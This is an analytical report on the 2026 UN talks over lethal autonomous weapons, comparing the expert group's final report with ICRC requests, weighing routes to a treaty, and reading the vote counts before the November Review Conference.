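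Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Their statements on Thursday are consistent with this. Russia said that several points in the revised draft still needed "fine-tuning". The United States wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle, which would probably include "explainability". Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the draft as it stood, and Switzerland called it the minimum needed to move forward. But the public record does not show who removed each word, because much of the remaining bargaining was informal. UNODA's meeting page lists no formal session for Friday morning.

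According to the chair, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances can be understood. This helps a commander decide whether to launch. It is less useful to an investigator afterwards, who needs records of what the weapon sensed. It also does not clearly require anyone to know which features of a vehicle the software reacts to.

### Adoption and the date

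By late Friday the report was still unfinished. In den Bosch "stopped the clock" and called delegates back for half past seven that evening. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day.

This explains why published dates differ. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reproduces his post. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, while Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) refers to the night of Friday the 4th. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September, which is the official date even if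 it was already Saturday in Geneva when the talks ended.

### The final report against the ICRC's list

In August the ICRC had named the provisions it considered essential and proposed two additions. The table compares that list with the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table uses the paragraph numbers of the July draft because deletions and other changes shifted the later numbering.

| What the ICRC wanted | July paragraph | Result | What happened |
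|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization of LAWS | 25 | Kept | New wording, with most of the scope preserved by the chair's explanation |
| Prohibitions, including weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | 31–33 | Kept | The report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law |
| Prohibition dealing with manufacturing | 34 | Missing | The chair removed it on 3 September |
| Human judgement and control | 36 | Weakened | "Human" no longer stands before "control", and the legal basis is narrower |
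| Detailed measures of control | 36(a)–(d) | Weakened | Measures remain, but the reference to ethical considerations is gone |
| Testing and reliability throughout a weapon's life | 38, 39 | Weakened | Measures to reduce risk remain, without references to reliability or to design and development |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | 39(c) | Missing | A requirement that use and effects "can be understood" remains |
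| Ban on LAWS that target people | 35 bis (new) | Missing | The group did not add it |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | 36(b) bis (new) | Missing | The group did not add it |

The second row is probably the most valuable to the ICRC. Human Rights Watch's fairly detailed list of losses did not include the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. But the ICRC had treated paragraphs 32 and 39(c) as a pair, and only the prohibition in paragraph 32 survived intact.

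The loss of the ethical reference is harder to attribute. On 1 September, India and Italy had spoken in favour of keeping it, so the division was not simply between governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not.

Human Rights Watch also says that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. But In den Bosch's own summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably a little broader because, as Portugal had pointed out, human rights law also applies in armed conflict. The United States, however, had proposed that phrase to keep the focus on the rules governing attacks. Governments may well continue to read it both ways.

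The ICRC's first request in June was that states "further strengthen" the rolling text, but the text they agreed was weaker than the July draft. It looks better beside the 2023 report, from which Pakistan said the group had cut nearly all the substance. The United Kingdom called the agreed text a significant milestone, in den Bosch called it "a monumental result", and Russia and China welcomed it. Austria said that the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations" but still saw a solid basis for a negotiating mandate.

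Campaigners were divided between anger at the cuts and a wish to use the remaining text. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to AFP. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" yet sufficient for launching negotiations. It had told delegates on 1 September, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that adopting anything less than the existing draft would undo their progress. The two statements are hard to reconcile except as tactics, since calling the adopted text inadequate would have given opponents of a treaty a reason to ask for more years of discussion.

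### The two recommendations

In March, in den Bosch had planned to leave out recommendations altogether, so that arguments about the next step would not hold up the substance. Russia had said that their absence would not be a tragedy. The final report nevertheless makes two recommendations to the Seventh Review Conference:

1. that it consider and endorse the set of elements and other possible measures, without prejudging the nature of any instrument and "without prejudice to the result of future discussions";
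2. that it decide by consensus on the possible modalities of the group's future work.

The ICRC had wanted the GGE to send its work to the conference as a basis for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Neither recommendation mentions negotiations. Under the first, governments would approve the content of a text but leave its legal force open, as the 2023 mandate had. Türkiye said that the qualifications attached to this recommendation were essential to its joining the consensus. It also put on record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

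The second recommendation concerns how the GGE would continue. "Modalities" can cover the length of its meetings or the terms of a new mandate, and because decisions required consensus, any party could block a mandate to negotiate. Even stronger wording would not have bound the conference, because the GGE can only advise it. The conference could have fully followed both recommendations by endorsing the elements and sending the experts back for more discussion.

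## Choosing a route to a treaty

The GGE's elements could become binding only through a treaty, and governments that wanted one had three ways to get it. They could persuade the Review Conference to agree on a negotiating mandate by consensus. A majority of CCW parties could call a separate conference under Article 8 of the convention. Or willing states could negotiate outside the CCW, by themselves or through the UN General Assembly. In June 2026 the ICRC asked states to launch negotiations at the Review Conference. Its *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) had been less specific, citing a decision to negotiate a CCW protocol as one example of a path to binding rules.

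### A mandate by consensus

In the usual CCW procedure, the parties agree on a mandate, a group negotiates a text, and a later meeting of the parties adopts it. Each step requires consensus, so a government that does not block the mandate can still block the text during negotiation or at adoption. The consensus rule comes from how the parties have chosen to run their meetings and is not in the convention's provisions on new protocols.

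The parties used this procedure to ban blinding lasers, the ICRC's main example of early action. They adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, at their first Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC explains that states objected to these weapons because they caused unnecessary suffering and offended the principles of humanity and the public conscience, even though they were not designed to kill.

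Governments gave up little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. A Chinese company had put a portable one on sale and the United States had developed prototypes, but no army relied on such weapons, and an army that could blind an enemy soldier could usually shoot him instead. In September 1995 the US Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, which made consensus much easier. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued most, such as those that guide bombs. It requires only that they take feasible precautions against blinding people with them.

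Autonomy is harder to give up than blinding lasers because engineers can add it to drones, guns and missiles, and it is most useful where jamming cuts pilots off from their aircraft, as in Ukraine. The comparison is fairer if it covers only the weapons that the ICRC would ban. Drones that hunt people are a fairly narrow category, and they repel many people who accept other weapons, as blinding lasers do. But such drones could also help an outnumbered army hold its line, which blinding lasers could not.

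The absence of blinding lasers from battlefields is also weak evidence that the ban kept them away, since armies had little need for them anyway. Related technology kept developing, and by 2021 the ICRC was reporting significant changes in high-energy lasers and in "dazzling" lasers, which are meant to blind only temporarily. Protocol IV does show that the CCW can ban a weapon before it spreads, if the major powers have already decided they can do without it. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council eventually joined the protocol.

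Norway recommended a different precedent at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. It pointed to the mandates on explosive remnants of war, which are unexploded and abandoned munitions that can still kill people after the fighting stops. Those mandates provided for meetings of specialists alongside the negotiations. The parties set up an expert group in December 2001, told it a year later to negotiate an instrument, and adopted the result as Protocol V in November 2003.

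The 2002 mandate did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. States decided this during the talks, so an open-ended mandate can lead to a protocol. But the 2002 mandate did tell the group to negotiate, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept that word in November 2026. Protocol V was also easier for armed forces to accept because it does not ban any weapon. Its parties have to clear explosive remnants after a war, record and share information about the munitions they used, and help victims.

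The same expert group also worked on anti-vehicle mines, but an attempt to conclude a protocol on them between 2003 and 2006 failed, according to the ICRC. Instead, 25 parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel but not Russia or China, made a political declaration. They promised, among other things, not to use these mines outside marked areas unless the mines were detectable and could destroy or neutralise themselves. France and the United Kingdom said they would need 15 years to comply fully. Anti-vehicle mines caused 569 recorded casualties in 2018, more than half of them civilians, but the parties did not make the mines a separate agenda item over the next three years.

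Largely the same states and experts worked on both subjects, using much the same procedure, but only one subject led to a protocol. The most likely explanation is that some military powers did not want new limits on their anti-vehicle mines. In that case, a well-drafted mandate on autonomous weapons would help only if the main military powers were already willing to accept some limits.

The CCW has also become harder to work through since 2003. Its annual meeting in November 2025 shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

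### A conference called by a majority

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) offers a way around a blocked Review Conference. It works as follows:

1. Any party may at any time propose a protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover.
2. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary (its official keeper), notifies all the parties and asks whether to convene a conference.
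3. If a majority agrees, and that majority includes at least 18 parties, the Secretary-General must "promptly" convene the conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

The United Nations' official register, *Chapter XXVI*, lists 128 parties, so a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives the same figure. On the natural reading, Article 8 requires a majority of all parties, not just of those that reply, so a government that ignores the Secretary-General's letter counts the same as one that refuses. Article 8 sets no deadline for replies.

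In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than a majority requires. But a government can support negotiations and still dislike bypassing Russia and the United States to get them. If two of the 66 held back and nobody replaced them, the proposal would fail. At the September meeting, Panama said that Article 8 would be interesting to explore. It also doubted that the GGE was worth keeping if the experts were only going to repeat the past ten years of discussions, and suggested cutting the group to five days a year if it got another mandate of the same kind.

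A majority of states can open the conference, but may not be enough to adopt a protocol there. Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the conference that drew up the convention adopted it by consensus in 1980. Opponents would argue that a protocol therefore needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that the phrase means only adoption by an international conference. They could add that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on making treaties, lets a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless it decides otherwise.

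Both readings are defensible. No past case settles the question, because states adopted the first three protocols together with the convention and the later ones through Review Conferences and annual meetings. Delegates would probably have to resolve a dispute over the rules of procedure before discussing weapons.

If states settled on consensus, agreement could be harder to reach because states outside the CCW may participate fully. Iran and North Korea have not joined the CCW, and in March 2013 they and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Under a two-thirds rule, a few such objections would not prevent adoption, but a major power that lost the vote might deny that the result was a valid CCW protocol.

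The procedure may be most useful before anyone invokes it, because a government that wants to block a mandate at the Review Conference has to consider that a majority could start negotiations anyway, with more states taking part.

### Entry into force and who is bound

A CCW protocol, whichever procedure produced it, enters into force six months after twenty states have notified the Secretary-General that they consent to it. It then applies to those states. For a state that consents later, it enters into force six months after that state's own notification. A state outside the CCW would also have to join the convention and accept at least two of its protocols.

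A protocol could therefore take effect even if no major military power joined it. A government can also help shape a text, join the consensus on it and then not ratify it for years. The United Kingdom ratified Protocol V only in November 2024, 21 years after its adoption (United Kingdom, 2025).

Article 7 of the convention further limits a protocol's effect. If a state in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still follow it towards one another, but not towards that state unless it agrees to apply the protocol and notifies the Secretary-General. For example, if Finland accepted a ban on using drones that hunt people and Russia did not, the protocol would not stop Finland from using such drones against Russian soldiers in a war between them, though the general rules of IHL would still apply.

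This makes a CCW protocol less risky for a government with a dangerous neighbour, but it weakens the protection of soldiers and civilians. It is also poorly suited to a ban on development, because engineers build weapons in peacetime without knowing which enemy their army will face. Negotiators would have to make clear that the ban applies regardless of what other states have accepted.

States would also have to decide whether the protocol covered civil wars. The convention originally applied mainly to wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for parties that accept the amendment, but left the scope of future protocols open.

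### Treaties made outside the CCW

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. A government can start that process without a vote by inviting others to negotiate, and those that come choose their own rules.

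Canada took negotiations on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW parties had tightened their mine protocol without banning the mines, and that October Canada invited states to sign a ban within 14 months. The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and when the other states refused, it announced that it would not sign. In December 122 states signed the treaty, without the United States, Russia, China or India.

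Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar course at first. In November 2006 the Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a protocol on them, so Norway invited willing states to make a treaty. In May 2008, 107 states adopted it in Dublin. But states continued discussing cluster munitions in the CCW, and in November 2011 its Fourth Review Conference considered a weaker protocol that would have banned those made before 1980 while allowing many newer ones. The United States backed it as a way to reach the countries that held most of the world's stocks. About 50 states, many of them members of the stricter treaty, opposed the protocol, and the conference did not adopt it.

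Consensus lets states that want strong rules block weak ones, although critics usually complain that it protects states that want no new rules. In 2011, states that wanted strong rules on cluster munitions blocked a weaker CCW protocol. They reasonably feared that it would give the weapons new legitimacy, but blocking it left the largest holders with no specific rules on them. A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons could lead to the same result. If its members later rejected a milder CCW protocol, Russia and the United States would remain under general IHL alone.

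States can also go through the General Assembly, which can convene a negotiating conference or adopt a treaty text itself. It decides by a majority of the members present and voting, or by two-thirds on what the UN Charter calls important questions. Five days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, so a major power may later join a treaty it did not vote for. Russia also abstained and has not joined. The United States voted in favour and signed but never ratified. In 2017, a conference convened by the Assembly adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

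The table compares what each route requires.

| | Review Conference mandate | Article 8 conference | Treaty outside the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting negotiations | Consensus of the parties | 65 of 128 parties | An invitation, or a General Assembly vote |
| Adopting the text | Consensus in practice | Disputed: consensus or two-thirds | Whatever rules the participants choose |
| Entry into force | 20 consents, then six months | 20 consents, then six months | Set by the treaty (40 ratifications for landmines, 30 for cluster munitions) |
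| Effect against an enemy that has not joined | Normally none | Normally none | Full effect if modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions bans |

The last row matters a great deal to armies because members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties promise never to use these weapons "under any circumstances", even against an enemy that uses them.

### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

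Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that they needed a weapon that Russia had never given up. In October 2025, while the withdrawals were pending, the ICRC (2025) urged states not to neglect or abandon disarmament treaties.

The withdrawals support the view that a ban is hard to sustain when a likely enemy stays out. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose the same countries, since governments that expected to face Russian drones would be under the most pressure to leave. CCW members can also withdraw, but they have to give a year's notice, compared with six months under the landmine treaty. Under both treaties, a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends.

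However, the five withdrawals do not show that including Russia would have solved the problem. Russia and the five all belong to the CCW's amended mine protocol, yet Ukraine is one of the most heavily mined countries in the world. The five also did not turn against weapons law in general. Finland, one of the five, is among the more than 40 governments behind a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted in support of negotiations on autonomous weapons. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty.

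The mine ban treaty's influence on countries that haven't joined it is hard to judge. For years the United States produced and exported almost no anti-personnel mines, but its moratorium on exports dates from 1992, before the treaty existed. In November 2024 it approved sending such mines to Ukraine, which was a member. The treaty seems to have created some of the stigma that campaigners hope for from a ban, but too little to survive a major war in Europe.

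### Universality against strength

At the September 2026 meeting, several governments warned against fragmentation, in which separate forums produce competing rules. According to the United Nations transcript, South Africa cautioned that moving the subject out of the CCW could deepen divisions. India wanted to avoid "parallel mandates or parallel set of rules". South Korea stressed the need to include all the major states, and Russia said that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

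South Africa wanted the CCW to begin negotiations, since keeping the talks there was a way to get rules that the major powers would share. India wanted more time for deliberation. Russia saw no case for new restrictions, and keeping the talks in the CCW let it block any new rules.

It is reasonable to worry that competing rules would cause practical problems. If France accepted a ban on weapons that target people and the United States did not, a joint operation would need separate instructions for each army. French officers would have to know whether they could share target data with an American swarm. The cluster munitions treaty has a special article on joint operations with non-members for this reason. Competing definitions would cause more trouble, since a manufacturer's munition might count as an autonomous weapon under one treaty but not the other. States could avoid much of that trouble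 by using the GGE's characterization in any treaty they made elsewhere.

Singapore objected to a premature treaty, arguing that one without the states most capable of developing and using the weapons would hardly be effective. A breakaway treaty would probably have this weakness at first. A treaty among the governments behind the 2025 working paper would include France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, India, Israel or Türkiye. It would also leave out Russia and Ukraine, whose armies are now testing self-targeting drones on each other.

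Others answered that waiting for the great military powers lets them control the outcome. Løvold wrote after the November conference that consensus can turn broad support for new law into a weak, non-binding compromise. Stop Killer Robots told governments that starting mattered more than the choice of forum, and that those which still valued international law should go ahead even if others would not join. The Philippines said that autonomous weapons concerned every state and should not be a matter mainly for the great military powers, though it did not call for leaving the CCW. Brazil considered the CCW the best path but thought states could not follow it indefinitely without results.

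Which side is right depends largely on what the military powers would accept if the talks continued. If they would accept meaningful limits in a few years, a breakaway treaty might lose the chance to bind them. Otherwise, more time in the CCW would only give armies longer to deploy the weapons. The record on mines suggests that these powers might accept some limits but not a ban. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the CCW's restrictions on how armies may use mines but refused the ban on anti-personnel mines.

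The same division on autonomous weapons would split the ICRC's request. A consensus protocol might require human judgement and control, because the GGE has already agreed on some such requirements. It would be much less likely to include a ban on weapons that target people, which the GGE left out of its text in September. A conference under Article 8 might adopt that ban by vote, but only if its supporters won the procedural argument, and the powers could then refuse to consent to the protocol. States could write the ban most easily outside the CCW, but it would protect people only from the armies of states that joined, and at first those would probably not be the states most likely to use such weapons.

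## Winning support for a negotiating mandate

The ICRC had asked the Review Conference to start negotiations, a step any party could block. Governments that agreed with the ICRC spent the year before the conference gathering supporters. By late summer 2026 they could claim a majority of the CCW's parties, but they had made less progress with the governments that wanted a different outcome.

### The joint statement and the 2025 resolution

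In September 2025 Brazil read a joint statement to the GGE on behalf of 42 states, saying they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument on the basis of the rolling text. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists 44 endorsers by mid-November. The ICRC counted 39 CCW parties behind this assessment, so about five of the 44, such as Nigeria and Thailand, were not parties and had no say in the convention's decisions.

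The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea were among the states missing from the list, along with the United States, Russia, China and India. The endorsers had also left open whether the "instrument" would be binding, so they had promised less than it might seem.

Austria and 30 co-sponsors then took a resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee, which adopted it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation". It also noted the UN Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a binding instrument, without joining them. The previous year's resolution had led to informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The new one only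 encouraged "further exchanges", without specifying their form.

Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that the resolution did not press for negotiations, though it saw the modest wording as an attempt to support the GGE's work without prejudging the outcome. The 156 governments had therefore voted to finish a text, and most had not said what they would do with it afterwards. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

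These totals are easy to confuse with those for two other resolutions the committee passed on 6 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the resolution on military AI in general passed by 166 to 5 and the one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with the United States and Russia opposing both.

### A majority of the parties

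By March 2026, more than 70 states reportedly favoured negotiations. That figure presumably included some states outside the CCW, since Stop Killer Robots counted only 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate when it briefed governments in August.

On 25 August, six days before the GGE's last session, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal of 2023. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

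During the GGE's session the following week, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties to the CCW. Both asked for the group's results to serve as the basis for negotiations. Ireland, which had coordinated Brazil's statement with Norway, later said that the two statements represented a majority of the parties, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

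The two groups cannot simply be added together, because some states may have been counted twice. African states such as Lesotho and Sierra Leone had endorsed Brazil's 2025 statement and may have done so again. Some of the 47 may also not have belonged to the CCW. Ireland's claim is still plausible because it fits the campaign's count of 66. But a group statement is weaker evidence of what each member wants than a signature is. Mali and Niger, for example, are African parties to the CCW that had voted against the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023.

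### What governments wanted in September

The preparatory meeting opened in Geneva the week after the GGE adopted its report. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper with options for the next step, ranging from continuing the existing discussions to calling a conference under Article 8. The table groups governments by what they said about the next mandate, though some left room to change their positions.

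| Preferred mandate | Governments |
|---|---|
| Negotiate an instrument, which most wanted to be binding | Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Philippines, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Switzerland |
| Negotiate if there is consensus, or find a balanced mandate | France, Peru |
| Build on the elements, without specifying negotiations | Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom |
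| More expert work or discussion | United States, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel |
| Keep the GGE as a forum for discussions | Russia |
| A "mutually acceptable mandate" | China |

The governments in the top row agreed that more discussion was not enough. Brazil called a mere continuation of the GGE's existing mandate "not an acceptable outcome", and Ireland said it would run counter to the needs of the moment. They differed on what the negotiators should produce. Austria wanted a protocol. Norway wanted the mandate to include a binding instrument as an aim but leave room for guidelines and other practical measures. Sri Lanka asked for a deadline and said that consensus "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress", but did not explain how the parties could proceed without it.

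France was ready to negotiate but did not insist on it. On the first day it hoped for "a new mandate to discuss a future instrument", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). On the second day it said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with everyone on a mandate that could win consensus. Germany, Italy, Spain and Peru, which had also endorsed the 2025 joint statement, did not make negotiations a condition either. Germany wanted to advance and deepen work on a "meaningful instrument", and Spain hoped for the best possible mandate.

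The United States asked for more time and a better-organised expert process. It expected to need a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, and suggested subgroups for particular legal or technical problems. It said this would be necessary "regardless of the words of a future mandate", and referred to the work required to develop an instrument. It had therefore not ruled out a mandate to produce one, as long as nobody decided in advance that the instrument would be a treaty.

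India wanted the GGE to have enough time to continue deliberating. It also proposed that governments use the group to compare how they were applying the agreed elements and the 2019 Guiding Principles at home, which would give the elements some practical effect without making them law. Japan wanted to work towards rules that could command consensus, while South Korea spoke only of "future discussions". Israel stressed that the GGE's report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome.

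Russia supported a new mandate for the GGE, but said the group "should remain a forum for discussions". This was the clearest statement against the ICRC's request, because it concerned both the kind of work the group would do and the legal force of the result.

China's position is less clear. It expected the conference to reach "through consensus-based negotiations a mutually acceptable mandate". This referred to negotiations over the mandate itself and did not express support for negotiating a treaty. On the opening day China had also favoured new rules for emerging technologies. It could have accepted several different outcomes without contradicting either statement.

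The ICRC, speaking as an observer, told the parties that the GGE's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Renewing the mandate was the easiest compromise available, and the ICRC wanted to show that it made no sense to tell the group to formulate elements it had already formulated. It said the only sensible step was to create the instrument that would contain them.

The GGE cut more from its text than Human Rights Watch's account suggested. The ICRC said that the prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons "was not retained in the final text", and Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. The report still affirms the general rules of IHL. The ICRC wanted negotiators to restore the prohibition and add the ban on weapons that target people, and it warned states not to use such gaps as a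 reason for delay. But the gaps also gave the United States grounds to ask for more expert work, since it too listed topics on which the group had run out of time.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, opened the meeting with a video message repeating the joint appeal. Austria, Panama and Cuba cited the appeal when they called for negotiations. Russia, the United States, India and China did not mention it when they described the mandates they wanted. The appeal seems to have helped governments that already agreed with it more than it persuaded the others.

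Procedure was another concern. The Non-Aligned Movement was due to nominate the conference's president but had no candidate, so in June the Western group put forward Switzerland's disarmament ambassador. At the preparatory meeting, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would speak only about their areas of expertise and accuse no state. It said the confirmation would be void if they ignored this. It also said its agreement set no precedent for later meetings, which left it free to raise the matter again in November.

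### The October vote and the last appeals

On 14 October Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) in New York. The speech was the ICRC's last chance to influence that year's resolution in public. The committee adopted the resolution later that month with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

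Whether the resolution met the ICRC's second request, to reaffirm the urgency of beginning negotiations, depends on its wording, not the number of votes. The GGE had now completed the elements, so the sponsors could not just repeat the main request of the 2025 resolution. They had to either ask the Review Conference to launch negotiations or use weaker wording, such as welcoming the elements and encouraging further work.

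Indirect evidence suggests that not all of the 163 governments committed themselves to a treaty. A few weeks later, halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It would have been odd for the campaign to publicise that number if 163 governments had just called for such an instrument. But the two counts may cover different groups of states, so this is weak evidence about the resolution's wording.

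On 12 November, four days before the conference opened, the ICRC (2026) published a statement by its president calling on states to stop machines from taking over warfare. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres then urged the conference by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

On the eve of the conference, an article in the Austrian tabloid Heute named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as opponents of binding rules (*Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, "These four states are blocking a ban on killer robots", 2026). The list is broadly right about who resisted a treaty, but the four states' positions differed. In September the United States had offered a fuller programme of work than Russia had, and India wanted governments to start comparing how they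 applied the elements.

### How to read the numbers

The published totals range from 42 to 163 because different people were counting different things.

| Date | Total | Source of the count | What the states endorsed | CCW parties among them |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42, later 44 | Joint statement read by Brazil | Readiness to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the rolling text | 39 |
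| November 2025 | 156 | First Committee vote | Completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" | At least 89 |
| August 2026 | 66 | Stop Killer Robots | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text | 66 |
| Early September 2026 | 47, plus the African parties | Joint statements read by Brazil and Algeria | Using the GGE's results as a basis for negotiations | A majority, according to Ireland |
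| October 2026 | 163 | First Committee vote | That year's resolution on autonomous weapons | At least 96 |
| November 2026 | 98 | Stop Killer Robots | A legally binding instrument | At most 98 |

The minimum figures for the two committee votes assume that every member that did not vote yes was a CCW party. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 126 belong to the CCW. (The other two CCW parties, the Holy See and Palestine, cannot vote in the Assembly.) In November 2025, 37 members voted no, abstained or did not vote, so at least 89 CCW parties voted yes. In October 2026, 30 members did not vote in favour, so at least 96 CCW parties did.

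Both figures are well above 65, which is a majority of the parties. But voting for the resolution in New York is easy for a government, because the resolution does not bind it. In Geneva the same government has to consider whether to spend years negotiating limits on its own weapons.

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* names the states that did not support the 2023 resolution. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, while China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States, Japan and South Korea are on neither list, yet none of them asked for a negotiating mandate three years later. A list of the states that opposed a resolution therefore understates how many have doubts about a treaty.

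The committee votes do not show rising support either. In 2023, 164 states voted in favour, and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the next year's result as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The total in favour fell to 156 in 2025, then rose to 163 in 2026, roughly its 2023 level. Lower participation explains much of the 2025 dip, since 177 states voted or abstained in both 2023 and 2024 but only 169 did in 2025. The share in favour stayed between 91% and 93% throughout.

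The full Assembly votes separately from the committee, so comparing one year's committee vote with another year's full Assembly vote can suggest a rise or fall that did not happen. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records 166 votes in favour in the full Assembly that December, compared with 164 a year later.

The joint statements are better evidence of growing support for negotiations. Their backing grew from 39 parties in 2025 to a claimed majority in September 2026, although many of the African governments whose support was decisive may have favored negotiations all along.

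AFP reported in September that 128 countries had agreed on the GGE's text. That is the CCW's whole membership, including Russia and Türkiye, and all were counted as agreeing because none objected. Agreeing to the text did not commit any of them to negotiations.

### Why a majority was not enough

If all 98 states in the campaign's last count belonged to the CCW, they would make up 77% of its parties, more than enough for a two-thirds vote. But the conference could agree on a mandate only if none of the other 30 parties objected. Those parties did not have to support the mandate, since staying silent would have been enough.

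A large majority can still put pressure on the remaining governments, because a government that blocks a decision alone can expect to take the blame without sharing it with other objectors. Winning over the United States and India would have left Russia more exposed, although Russia could still have objected. Russia had already voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023 with only four others, so there was little reason to think isolation alone would change its mind.

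Supporters of negotiations could also have blocked a weak mandate, as Brazil and Ireland hinted when they rejected a simple renewal. But without a mandate, the GGE would have had no further work. Russia saw no case for new restrictions, so it could accept that result more easily than governments that wanted a treaty. A threat by Brazil or Ireland to end the talks was believable only if they had somewhere else to negotiate, such as an Article 8 conference. It became less believable when France and others announced in advance that they would accept any mandate that could win consensus.

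The GGE had settled its report by dropping or softening whatever a few governments would not accept. If the parties settled the mandate the same way, the easiest concession would be to leave out any commitment to "negotiate" or to make the result "legally binding", the parts the ICRC most wanted.

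## What the November 2026 conference decided

When the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, governments had proposed three mandates for the GGE. They negotiated over these all week without adopting an agenda, and agreed on a fourth version in the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

### The rival mandates

Most of the bargaining concerned a draft by Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and the incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer released it on 23 October. Under the draft, the GGE would have negotiated for 15 days in both 2027 and 2028, and then submitted a draft protocol. Schialer and the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, began discussing it privately with other missions on 28 October. Løvold works for Lex International,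 a legal group that favours a treaty, so his detailed accounts of the bargaining come from one side of the argument.

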